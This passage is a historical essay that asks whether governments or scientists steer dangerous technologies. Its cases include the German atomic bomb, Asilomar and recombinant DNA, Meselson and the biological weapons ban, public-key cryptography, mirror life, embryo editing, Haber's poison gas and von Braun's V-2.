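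A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that two cases do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield agreed, saying he had meant the stories as warnings. He also mentions cases where governments underestimated their rivals. American officials, for example, expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four.

### What Germany could have built

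The case of the German bomb depends partly on whether the danger was ever real. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) use the costs and timetable of the American project to work out what Germany could have managed.

They rule out a uranium bomb. Such a bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge cost $1.2 billion, about one and a half times as much as Germany's V-2 rocket programme, and by the end of the war they were using nearly 1 per cent of American electricity. Germany would also have had to protect such plants from bombing.

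Plutonium was a better prospect. It forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and chemists can then extract it. The American plutonium works cost about half as much as the V-2. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940, though they think success would have been very unlikely even with that start.

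The actual German project was nowhere near this, and none of its reactors ever sustained a chain reaction. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms. The Germans had chosen to build reactors with heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. The first American reactor of this type held more than four times as much heavy water as the last German one, yet ran at only 0.3 megawatts. At that power, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about seventy years.

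Historians still disagree about what the German scientists were trying to do. Mark Walker, the leading authority, concluded in 2024 that they did as much as they could with the materials they had, though the state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Popp and colleagues reject the claim that the scientists did all they could. They say that nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function, and that an army report of February 1942 praised plutonium but described no practical work on it. Wellerstein credits the Germans with somewhat more knowledge, pointing out that army scientists estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which was about right. All three accounts agree that there was no large bomb programme.

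Even so, the Allied scientists acted reasonably. Ord argues that a German bomb was a serious threat given what was known at the time, and that it still looks like one in hindsight. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. The German government supported uranium research early, and by July 1940 its scientists had realized that plutonium might work as an explosive. In the same year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, explained to the British government how a uranium bomb could work. They wrote that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, so deterrence was their stated aim from the start. With an enemy like Hitler, a small chance was enough to justify going ahead, as in the example with −8.

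Ord also says that Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States did on the atomic bomb. Popp and colleagues' figures do not support this, because the V-2 cost about two billion marks and the bomb about two billion dollars, and a dollar was worth 2.5 marks. But they judge that the two programmes burdened their countries' economies similarly, so Germany could probably have paid for a plutonium project.

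Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to begin. It is harder to say whether the Allies should have known by 1942 or 1943 that Germany was far behind. Ord finds it surprising that they did so little spying on the German project. They could also have learned a good deal from German journals. Popp and colleagues count about 500 articles on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published in them during the war, many by people a bomb programme would have needed. Peierls studied the journals for the first few years and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote about a newly published German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. A cautious officer could not have cancelled the project on such evidence, but it was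 a good reason to investigate further.

The comparison between Britain and Germany is a problem for the view that competition decides everything. Both countries were at war and had capable physicists, and both governments knew that a bomb might be possible. In Britain, two physicists volunteered an account of how to make one. No German physicist did, and Popp and colleagues think this was the main reason the German authorities never had a basis for a decision. Germany's shortage of materials and its early victories also mattered. But if a state's choice depends on what it believes about a weapon and a rival, the people who inform it have some influence over the outcome.

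### Technologies that states gave up

States have sometimes renounced weapons they already had or could have built. Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted gun-making after they unified the country, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries, though historians dispute how far they fell out of use. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War and the fighting in Angola were ending. Neither case is much evidence against Dafoe's view, because the shoguns had no serious rival until American warships arrived in 1853, and South Africa gave up its bombs when the threat was receding.

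Competition explains Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons less well. Sweden had researched them since the 1940s and had the physicists and reactors to go further, but it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when the Soviet Union was as strong as ever. The United States gave up weapons it already had when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own programme after the ban that followed, assuming that the Americans would cheat. The United States still lost little by holding back.

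Defenders of the competition view can reply that Sweden counted on American protection and that the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so neither needed what it gave up. That may well be true, but if the only evidence that a technology was useful is that states kept it, no case could count against the theory.

To avoid this, a historian would have to judge usefulness before knowing the outcome. The historian could, for example, list every weapon that the general staffs of several countries considered promising in 1950, then record which states adopted each one and what had happened to the states that did not after ten and fifty years. If Dafoe is right, the states that declined a weapon should have adopted it later or lost ground to rivals, especially if they had a strong and hostile neighbour. If many of them came to no harm, their governments had more freedom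 to decline than they supposed.

The same historian could compare what each government believed about its rivals with the evidence later found in the archives. That would show whether the missile gap was typical or whether mistakes like the one about the Soviet atomic bomb are just as common. Belfield calls this an open question and suggests starting with the United States during and after the Second World War, where the records are unusually good. But a country that rich could afford to race when no rival was racing, and poorer states may have checked more carefully.

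## The view that scientists can steer a technology

Frisch and Peierls influenced the British government with a memorandum because they knew something about uranium that its officials did not. Later scientists used other means. Molecular biologists in the 1970s stopped some of their own experiments, the biologist Matthew Meselson argued against germ weapons inside the White House, and a few cryptographers published methods that an intelligence agency would have preferred to keep secret. They all got much of what they asked for. The usual objection is that scientists succeed only where the funder or government has little to lose. If so, their successes are evidence of its indifference more than of their influence.

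### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his student Janet Mertz were planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues, could not rule out the danger and postponed the experiment.

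By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had a general method for copying foreign genes in bacteria. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut in the same way. This let them join a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, so the bacteria copied the gene too. Boyer described the work at a conference that June. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

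The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter that Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. Their stated aim was only to prevent accidents, and they expected most of the research to go on.

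Scientists everywhere observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH when it issued its rules, gives the fullest account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. About 150 molecular biologists attended, along with sixteen journalists who had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. The biologists disagreed with one another. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, won support for "biological containment", the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

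On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labour might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, likewise thinks they accepted restrictions because they feared harsher ones from the government. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and about four people voted against it the next day. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter.

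The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), let most work resume and matched the precautions to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed airlocks and filtered air, and had to shower on leaving. The statement deferred experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, as well as cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products. An NIH committee adopted the provisional text as interim rules the day after the meeting closed.

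The NIH guidelines of June 1976 followed the same plan. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The agency paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding grants. It did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

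The NIH gave up little by agreeing. It had paid for most of the conference, and it wanted the research to continue without an accident or a scandal. The seven-month pause affected only a few types of experiment, and much of the burden fell on the scientists, who had to find secure laboratories or wait. The objection is hard to answer on the evidence up to 1976.

Commercial interest raised the stakes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Berg knew of the application before Asilomar, but few other participants did. Cobb thinks that if they had known, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. In April 1976, Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make drugs with the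 technique.

The rules then affected a commercial race to produce human insulin in bacteria. They were strict about human DNA, so Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech avoided the problem by having chemists assemble a synthetic gene, and it succeeded first, in 1978. At UCSF, researchers cloning the rat insulin gene broke the NIH rules. Yi takes this as a sign that the rules had little effect once there was money to be made. That seems too strong, since the rules sent Gilbert's group to England and gave Genentech's method an advantage. The biologists had changed how people did the work, though they had not slowed its commercial use much.

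### Who made genetic engineering governable?

On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard should build a P3 laboratory. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, disliked Harvard and warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. After a second hearing in July 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to the P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Cambridge Day (2026), a local newspaper, reports that the halt eventually lasted six months. The council also appointed a review board of residents who had never done biological research, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company.

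The board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead. The council passed its recommendations into law in February 1977 by nine votes to none. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), everyone doing this research in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for their work. The city also required EK2 organisms in P3 laboratories, tests for bacteria escaping into workers' guts, and a community representative on each institution's safety committee. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and set a fine of $200 a day. Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to say that none of the federal, state or local proposals became law.

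The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser base their main argument in *We've Been Here Before* on these events. They consider self-policing a small part of a much larger process, although Asilomar is famous as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Residents of Cambridge, Ann Arbor, Princeton and other towns argued over the rules for months, and none of these towns simply adopted the scientists' proposals. Aidinoff and Kaiser think this open negotiation won the public trust that allowed research to flourish, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

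Some evidence supports the last step. Scheffler (2025), a historian at MIT, finds that local rule-making around Boston helped commercial laboratories to operate. The chairman of Cambridge's biosafety committee told Cambridge Day that clear local oversight helped attract the company Biogen in 1983. But Biogen was also near two leading universities, and Genentech prospered in California without Cambridge's rules.

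The main reply to Aidinoff and Kaiser is that scientists decided what the residents would argue about. The Cambridge ordinance adopts the NIH guidelines and then adds to them. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes the board's rules as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The quarrel was over a P3 laboratory, a category from a scheme that grew out of Asilomar. Scientists' caution also added to the alarm. Researchers in Cambridge voluntarily paused their work while the city considered the matter, and one resident recalled to Cambridge Day that people took this as an admission of guilt.

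The organisers of Asilomar also kept some subjects off the agenda. David Baltimore, opening the meeting, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and of military uses. The committee considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who controlled research, but did not invite him. The meeting did not formally discuss an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which asked for public participation before work resumed. In an email quoted by the campaign group Biosafety Now in *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright says she thinks the conference served to support an earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls under the NIH, so the organisers had to exclude the fundamental questions.

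In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists at the original Asilomar conference described a reunion twenty-five years later, where participants agreed that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had limited it to questions of safety. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually led to distrust.

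Both sides can be right about Cambridge, because they are discussing different powers. The council had the right to ban the research. The biologists did not, but they had defined the hazard, the categories and the remedies before the council met. They had less influence on the issues they had left out, such as private profit, which went almost unregulated.

Scientists also helped to dissuade Congress from regulating the research. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill for a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Cohen was among the scientists who campaigned against legislation. Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones, but The Harvard Crimson reports that the university withdrew its support from one bill when an amendment weakened that provision.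 No federal law passed. The evidence also helped the biologists' case, since a 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. Congress would probably have created Kennedy's commission if someone had fallen seriously ill.

It is harder to say what would have happened without Berg's letter. Pollack and others had raised the alarm before him, and two Harvard biologists who isolated a gene in 1969 had publicly warned about genetic manipulation. Some other group would probably have demanded controls within a few years. If that group had resembled Science for the People, it would have asked about ownership and eugenics as well as leaks from laboratories, and the rules might have been quite different.

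### Meselson and biological weapons

The biologists at Asilomar were restricting their own work, whereas Matthew Meselson wanted to stop an American military weapons programme that did not depend on his. Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist known for showing how DNA copies itself, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. He later recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre, where an officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason for the United States not to develop them, since a country with a large nuclear arsenal had no interest in showing poorer countries an inexpensive way to kill on the same scale.

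Meselson first tried publicly to change government policy in 1967, when he and other scientists delivered a petition with about 5,000 signatures to President Johnson. They asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, and for an end to the use of tear gas and crop-destroying chemicals in Vietnam. Johnson did neither. The petition is useful evidence of Meselson's aims because it was delivered before the government changed course.

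By 1969 Meselson had better access to the government, because Richard Nixon had become president and his national security adviser was Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard. Nixon ordered a review that year, and Meselson gave Kissinger's office papers arguing against the weapons. In November Nixon renounced all biological warfare and ordered the stockpiles destroyed. The announcement did not settle whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make, and the Army hoped to keep them. Meselson argued that making toxins in quantity would require much the same factories as germ weapons, so other countries would doubt that the United States had stopped. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins too. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972.

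Scientific advice was only one influence on the decision. In 1968 nerve gas from an Army test site in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, which turned Congress against the whole programme. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for the review himself and was willing to give the weapons up. The president's own science advisers reached a similar conclusion to Meselson's. Nixon would quite possibly have renounced germ weapons without Meselson. The decision on toxins is better evidence of scientists' influence, because the Army preferred an alternative and the arguments against that alternative were technical.

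The United States had something to lose by giving up its germ weapons, even though its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could infect people over a wide area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind. Meselson argued that the weapons' effectiveness was the problem, because other countries would be able to copy them. He showed that the programme worked against the government's existing aims, so he did not have to change those aims.

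The 1967 petition also covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, and Nixon kept both. Meselson then led a scientific mission there to study the damage from herbicides. As the mission presented its findings in December 1970, the White House announced that it would phase out the spraying. But by then American troops were leaving, and experiments had linked one of the chemicals to birth defects in mice. This sequence fits the objection well, because the government first gave up weapons it was not using, and gave up herbicides only when it needed them less.

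Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the convention has no formal process for inspections and that the secret Soviet programme went undetected under it. The United States later rejected one proposed method of verification, partly because inspectors might learn companies' secrets. Scientists had helped to obtain a ban, but governments were more willing to sign it than to accept the burdens of verifying it.

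### Public-key cryptography

The American intelligence services had a great deal to lose from good civilian cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible for reading foreign messages, and until the 1970s it had almost no domestic competition in making and breaking codes.

In the codes of that time, the sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so they had to exchange it safely before they could send coded messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this. In a public-key system, everyone has two mathematically related keys, one published and one private. Anyone can use the published key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it, and working out the private key from the published one would take impossibly long. Three MIT researchers, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, designed a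 practical version the next year. Diffie and Hellman's stated aim was to give ordinary people and businesses privacy as communication moved to computers.

The government first tried to restrict publication. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineers' institute that published much of the research, warning that presenting such work at international meetings might break the law on arms exports, which covered cryptography. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers told Hellman that they would defend him in court, but that he would have to serve any prison sentence himself. Hellman went ahead, and presented work by two of his students himself to spare them the risk. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on at least two inventions by civilians, then withdrew them after protests. In the early 1980s researchers agreed to let the NSA comment on papers before publication,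 but they could ignore its comments.

James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had also worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, so the public got nothing from it. The comparison with the American work is unusually clean because the science was the same but the rights to control it were different. It suggests that publication by independent academics mattered more than any one inventor's brilliance. American patrons were also divided. The Navy's research office helped to pay for the MIT system, while another part of the defence establishment worried about its release.

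Scientists can influence a technology more easily by publishing than by refusing to work on it. Scientists who halt an experiment need almost every capable colleague to join them, but one published paper is enough to make a method permanently public. Being replaceable usually weakens scientists, but it helped the cryptographers, because silencing Hellman would have achieved little if someone else could publish the same idea a year later.

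The government had more success limiting key length. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. When IBM designed a national encryption standard in the mid-1970s, the NSA pressed for a short key, and the two settled on 56 bits. Diffie and Hellman objected that a machine costing about $20 million could find such a key in a day, but the government adopted the standard in 1977. In the early 1990s, it usually limited keys in software sold abroad to 40 bits.

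In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, proved the critics' point by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
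| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The dispute over exports lasted longest. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong public-key encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. In 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls but give the government a spare key to every device. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the spare-key mechanism in 1994, and hardly anyone bought the chip. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case.

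In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government allowed companies to export ordinary commercial encryption of any key length after a review. It also let programmers post open-source code if they notified the authorities. Later that year it chose a new national encryption standard, with keys of at least 128 bits, through an open competition that two Belgians won.

This case is the best answer to the objection, because the NSA plainly cared and still lost, though not to the academics alone. They won the right to publish within a few years, largely by going ahead and publishing, but export controls survived for more than two decades after Diffie and Hellman's paper. The controls gave way only when software companies were losing foreign customers and internet commerce needed secure payments. The cryptographers had made strong encryption available, and by then the government as a whole had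 more to lose from weak encryption, although part of it still feared the strong kind.

Intelligence agencies also kept reading messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to weaken commercial products and standards from within. The scientists had largely decided which methods people could use but had less say over how well companies applied them.

### Mirror life

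Two current disputes offer a chance to judge scientists' influence before anyone knows the outcome. The first concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of such molecules.

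The same property would make the bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to one whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might multiply unchecked in people, animals, plants and soil.

In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these risks in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers not to try to make mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed the work was safe. They thought such an organism was at least ten years away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. She told Central Florida Public Media in *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that engineering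 something that doesn't exist in nature is very different from combining existing organisms, as biologists did in 1975.

Mirror life came up again in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Cobb, who attended, reports that the participants produced 27 "entreaties", one of them on mirror life. An entreaty needed support from only a tenth of the participants, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than the 1975 vote. In June 2026 Cambridge Day still presented mirror life as a subject for public debate, alongside AI and gene editing.

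Like Berg's letter, the call asks for voluntary restraint, but it came much earlier in the technology's development. Cobb thinks the timing matters because regulation becomes very difficult once large financial interests are involved. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without making a mirror organism, so companies lose little by agreeing to the halt. If the halt holds, it will therefore be weak evidence that scientists can restrain an unwilling patron, though it could still prevent a catastrophe. A harder test would come if a company found that mirror bacteria were the cheapest way to manufacture a valuable drug, or if a government suspected a rival of making them.

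### Heritable genome editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm can change the resulting child and that child's descendants. Baltimore had kept this subject off the agenda in 1975, but such editing became practical after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 Baltimore, Berg and others publicly discouraged any attempt to make babies with edited DNA. An international summit that year said it would be irresponsible to proceed without better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society.

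In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. With only a small team, he had broken a consensus against such editing that thousands of other scientists had respected. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The scientists' position has otherwise held up reasonably well in public. The third summit, in 2023, again opposed the practice, and Cobb reports that it is illegal in most countries. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. They had good commercial reasons to do so, since most of their members treat existing patients and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field.

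Some investors disagree. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it would not attempt a pregnancy until the research justified one. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also plans to correct disease genes in embryos. In the 1970s the NIH could enforce the biologists' rules by withholding grants, but neither company needs an NIH grant.

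US law still blocks these companies. Since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The same clause bars "three-person IVF", which combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a donor's egg. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy of the Center for Genetics and Society wrote that the procedure was still prohibited in the United States, but that clinics in countries without regulation were routinely offering it to foreign patients. Embryo editing could spread in the same way if one of the companies makes it work.

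Some governments may also choose to permit heritable editing. In November 2026, South Africa was still discussing whether the practice could become ethically and socially acceptable, and held a national dialogue on the question in Pretoria, according to Wits University. Scientists who oppose heritable editing can refuse to help or endorse a clinic, but an investor needs only a few competent embryologists who disagree and a country that will let them work.

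## The view that scientists wanted what their patrons wanted

On the fourth view, the contrast between well-meaning scientists and self-interested patrons is often false, because the scientists went looking for the money or shared the patron's aim. An embryologist who approves of heritable editing, for example, does not need an investor to persuade them, and the same may be true of many scientists remembered as having lost control of their work. Other scientists cared so much about solving the technical problem that they gave little thought to how the solution would be used.

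In Kevles's account, American physicists welcomed defence money after 1945, but they were planning to expand before the war ended. *Physics Between War and Peace* (Galison, 1988) describes how Edwin Kemble, a Harvard physicist, argued in late 1944 for a larger department. Kemble said the war had shown the importance of physics to "industry and national defense", and he proposed, among other things, a science centre costing up to $2 million. He told Harvard's president that the country needed more engineers with advanced training to keep up in "the technological race", and that universities could best help by doing pure science. Kemble was writing to his own university rather than seeking a military contract, so he raised the defence argument himself, whether he believed it or just found it useful.

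### Haber and poison gas

Fritz Haber is the clearest case of a scientist who shared his patron's aim. He had invented a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and was directing a chemical research institute in Berlin when war broke out in August 1914. He volunteered for military service. He wrote to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius that Germans saw it as "our ethical duty to take down our enemies" and force a lasting peace.

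The German army was interested in chemical weapons before Haber was. Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, trace the idea to a staff officer, who probably suggested it in September 1914. The army tried a sneezing powder and then a tear gas, and both failed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, then asked for something lethal, and Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. He wanted to fire it in shells, but the army was short of ammunition, so he suggested releasing it from cylinders. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online credits Falkenhayn with proposing the cylinders. Both accounts say Haber took up the work willingly.

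In this case the scientist was keener than the patron. Most senior officers distrusted the plan or thought it dishonourable, and Falkenhayn himself had doubts. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine along six kilometres of front. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured about 5,000. The army had so little confidence in the weapon that it had not brought up enough reserves to exploit the gap the gas opened in the Allied line.

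Haber then turned his institute over to gas warfare. By 1917 it had about 1,500 employees, including some 150 scientists and engineers, and Friedrich and James found no sign of notable resistance among the staff. The foundation that had funded the institute in peacetime complained only mildly. Several physicists and chemists who won Nobel Prizes, among them James Franck and Otto Hahn, served in the all-volunteer gas units.

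Haber disagreed with the army once, over mustard gas. In 1917 he told General Ludendorff that using it made sense only if Germany could win within a year, because by then the Allies would be making it too. The army used it that July, and the French were producing their own a year later. Haber's influence, which was great when he was proposing a weapon, was therefore much smaller when he advised holding one back. But his objection was to the timing, and he never expressed regret about gas.

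It is harder to say what would have happened without him. French troops had fired grenades filled with a toxic irritant in August 1914, and the German army already had a chemical weapons committee, so some use of gas was likely. But most of its generals disliked the idea and might well have dropped it after two failures if a prominent chemist had not pressed them to try again.

### Von Braun and the V-2

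Wernher von Braun wanted something different from his patron, the German army. He was an engineering student in Berlin and belonged to an amateur rocket club from 1930 to 1932. The army was interested in liquid-fuelled rockets as weapons, and in late 1932 it arranged for him to write a secret doctoral dissertation on them. The historian Michael Neufeld says in an interview for the National WWII Museum, *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), that von Braun grew more sympathetic to Hitler's government as it put money into rearmament. He joined the Nazi party in 1937 and became an SS officer in 1940, both apparently under pressure.

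Von Braun became famous after the war as an advocate of spaceflight, so his later statements are poor evidence of what he had wanted earlier. His arrest by the Gestapo in March 1944 is better evidence. According to Neufeld, he was apparently arrested because he and his colleagues had said, while drunk at a party, that Germany would probably lose the war and that their main task was to build a spaceship. The Gestapo was not a neutral source, but it had no reason to exaggerate his interest in spaceflight to impress later admirers.

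His employers got their weapon, the V-2, and Germany fired about 3,000 of them between September 1944 and March 1945, mainly at London and Antwerp. The missiles killed about 5,000 people, fewer than two each. Neufeld thinks Germany would have done better to spend the money on ordinary aircraft.

More people died making the V-2 than died in V-2 attacks. After a British air raid in August 1943, Hitler ordered production to move underground, and the SS sent concentration camp prisoners to enlarge a mine near Nordhausen. They slept in the tunnels while blasting went on day and night. By the end of the winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they died too. Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, puts the deaths in the Mittelbau camp system at 20,000 to 25,000, out of 60,000 prisoners. He attributes at least 10,000 of them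 to the V-2 and most of the others to a programme of underground aircraft factories. The figure of 10,000 leaves out prisoners who died on rocket work elsewhere. Nobody has counted them, but Neufeld thinks there could be as many as 10,000 more.

Leaders of the rocket programme and the armaments ministry chose this labour together; the SS did not impose it on unwilling engineers. The White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020) recounts that Arthur Rudolph, one of the engineers, inspected an aircraft plant that used camp prisoners, approved of the arrangement and agreed to the same one for the rocket centre at Peenemünde. In 1985, however, Rudolph wrote that he had learned "to my horror" that the underground factory would use slave labour. Von Braun did not make the decision, but he knew about the prisoners and later denied it.

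After the war the United States brought over von Braun and many of his colleagues. They built the US Army's Redstone missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead. Rockets derived from it launched the first American satellite in 1958 and the first American astronaut in 1961. The group then designed the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon in 1969. Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward intercontinental missiles and space launchers by as much as a decade.

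The German army did not simply use von Braun, since he got the spaceflight he wanted and the weapon it got was expensive and ineffective. But he still depended on patrons with their own reasons. The American government paid for the Moon landings largely to beat the Soviet Union.

### Ovchinnikov and Soviet biology

Soviet biologists reportedly made a similar exchange. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with support from Stalin and Khrushchev, had kept modern genetics out of Soviet teaching and research until 1964, and the country had fallen far behind. In the usual account, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won money for molecular biology by telling Soviet leaders that the field could produce new weapons. He was well placed to make this case because he was a rising Communist Party member and advised the Politburo on science.

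There is good evidence that the weapons programme existed. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and many former employees have described it. Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) dates the decision to expand it to the end of 1971. That was a few months before the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, whereas Belfield places the decision after the signing.

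Ovchinnikov's part is less certain. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone to win political support. But these scientists worked in the civilian branch and lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. All the government documents from the time remain secret.

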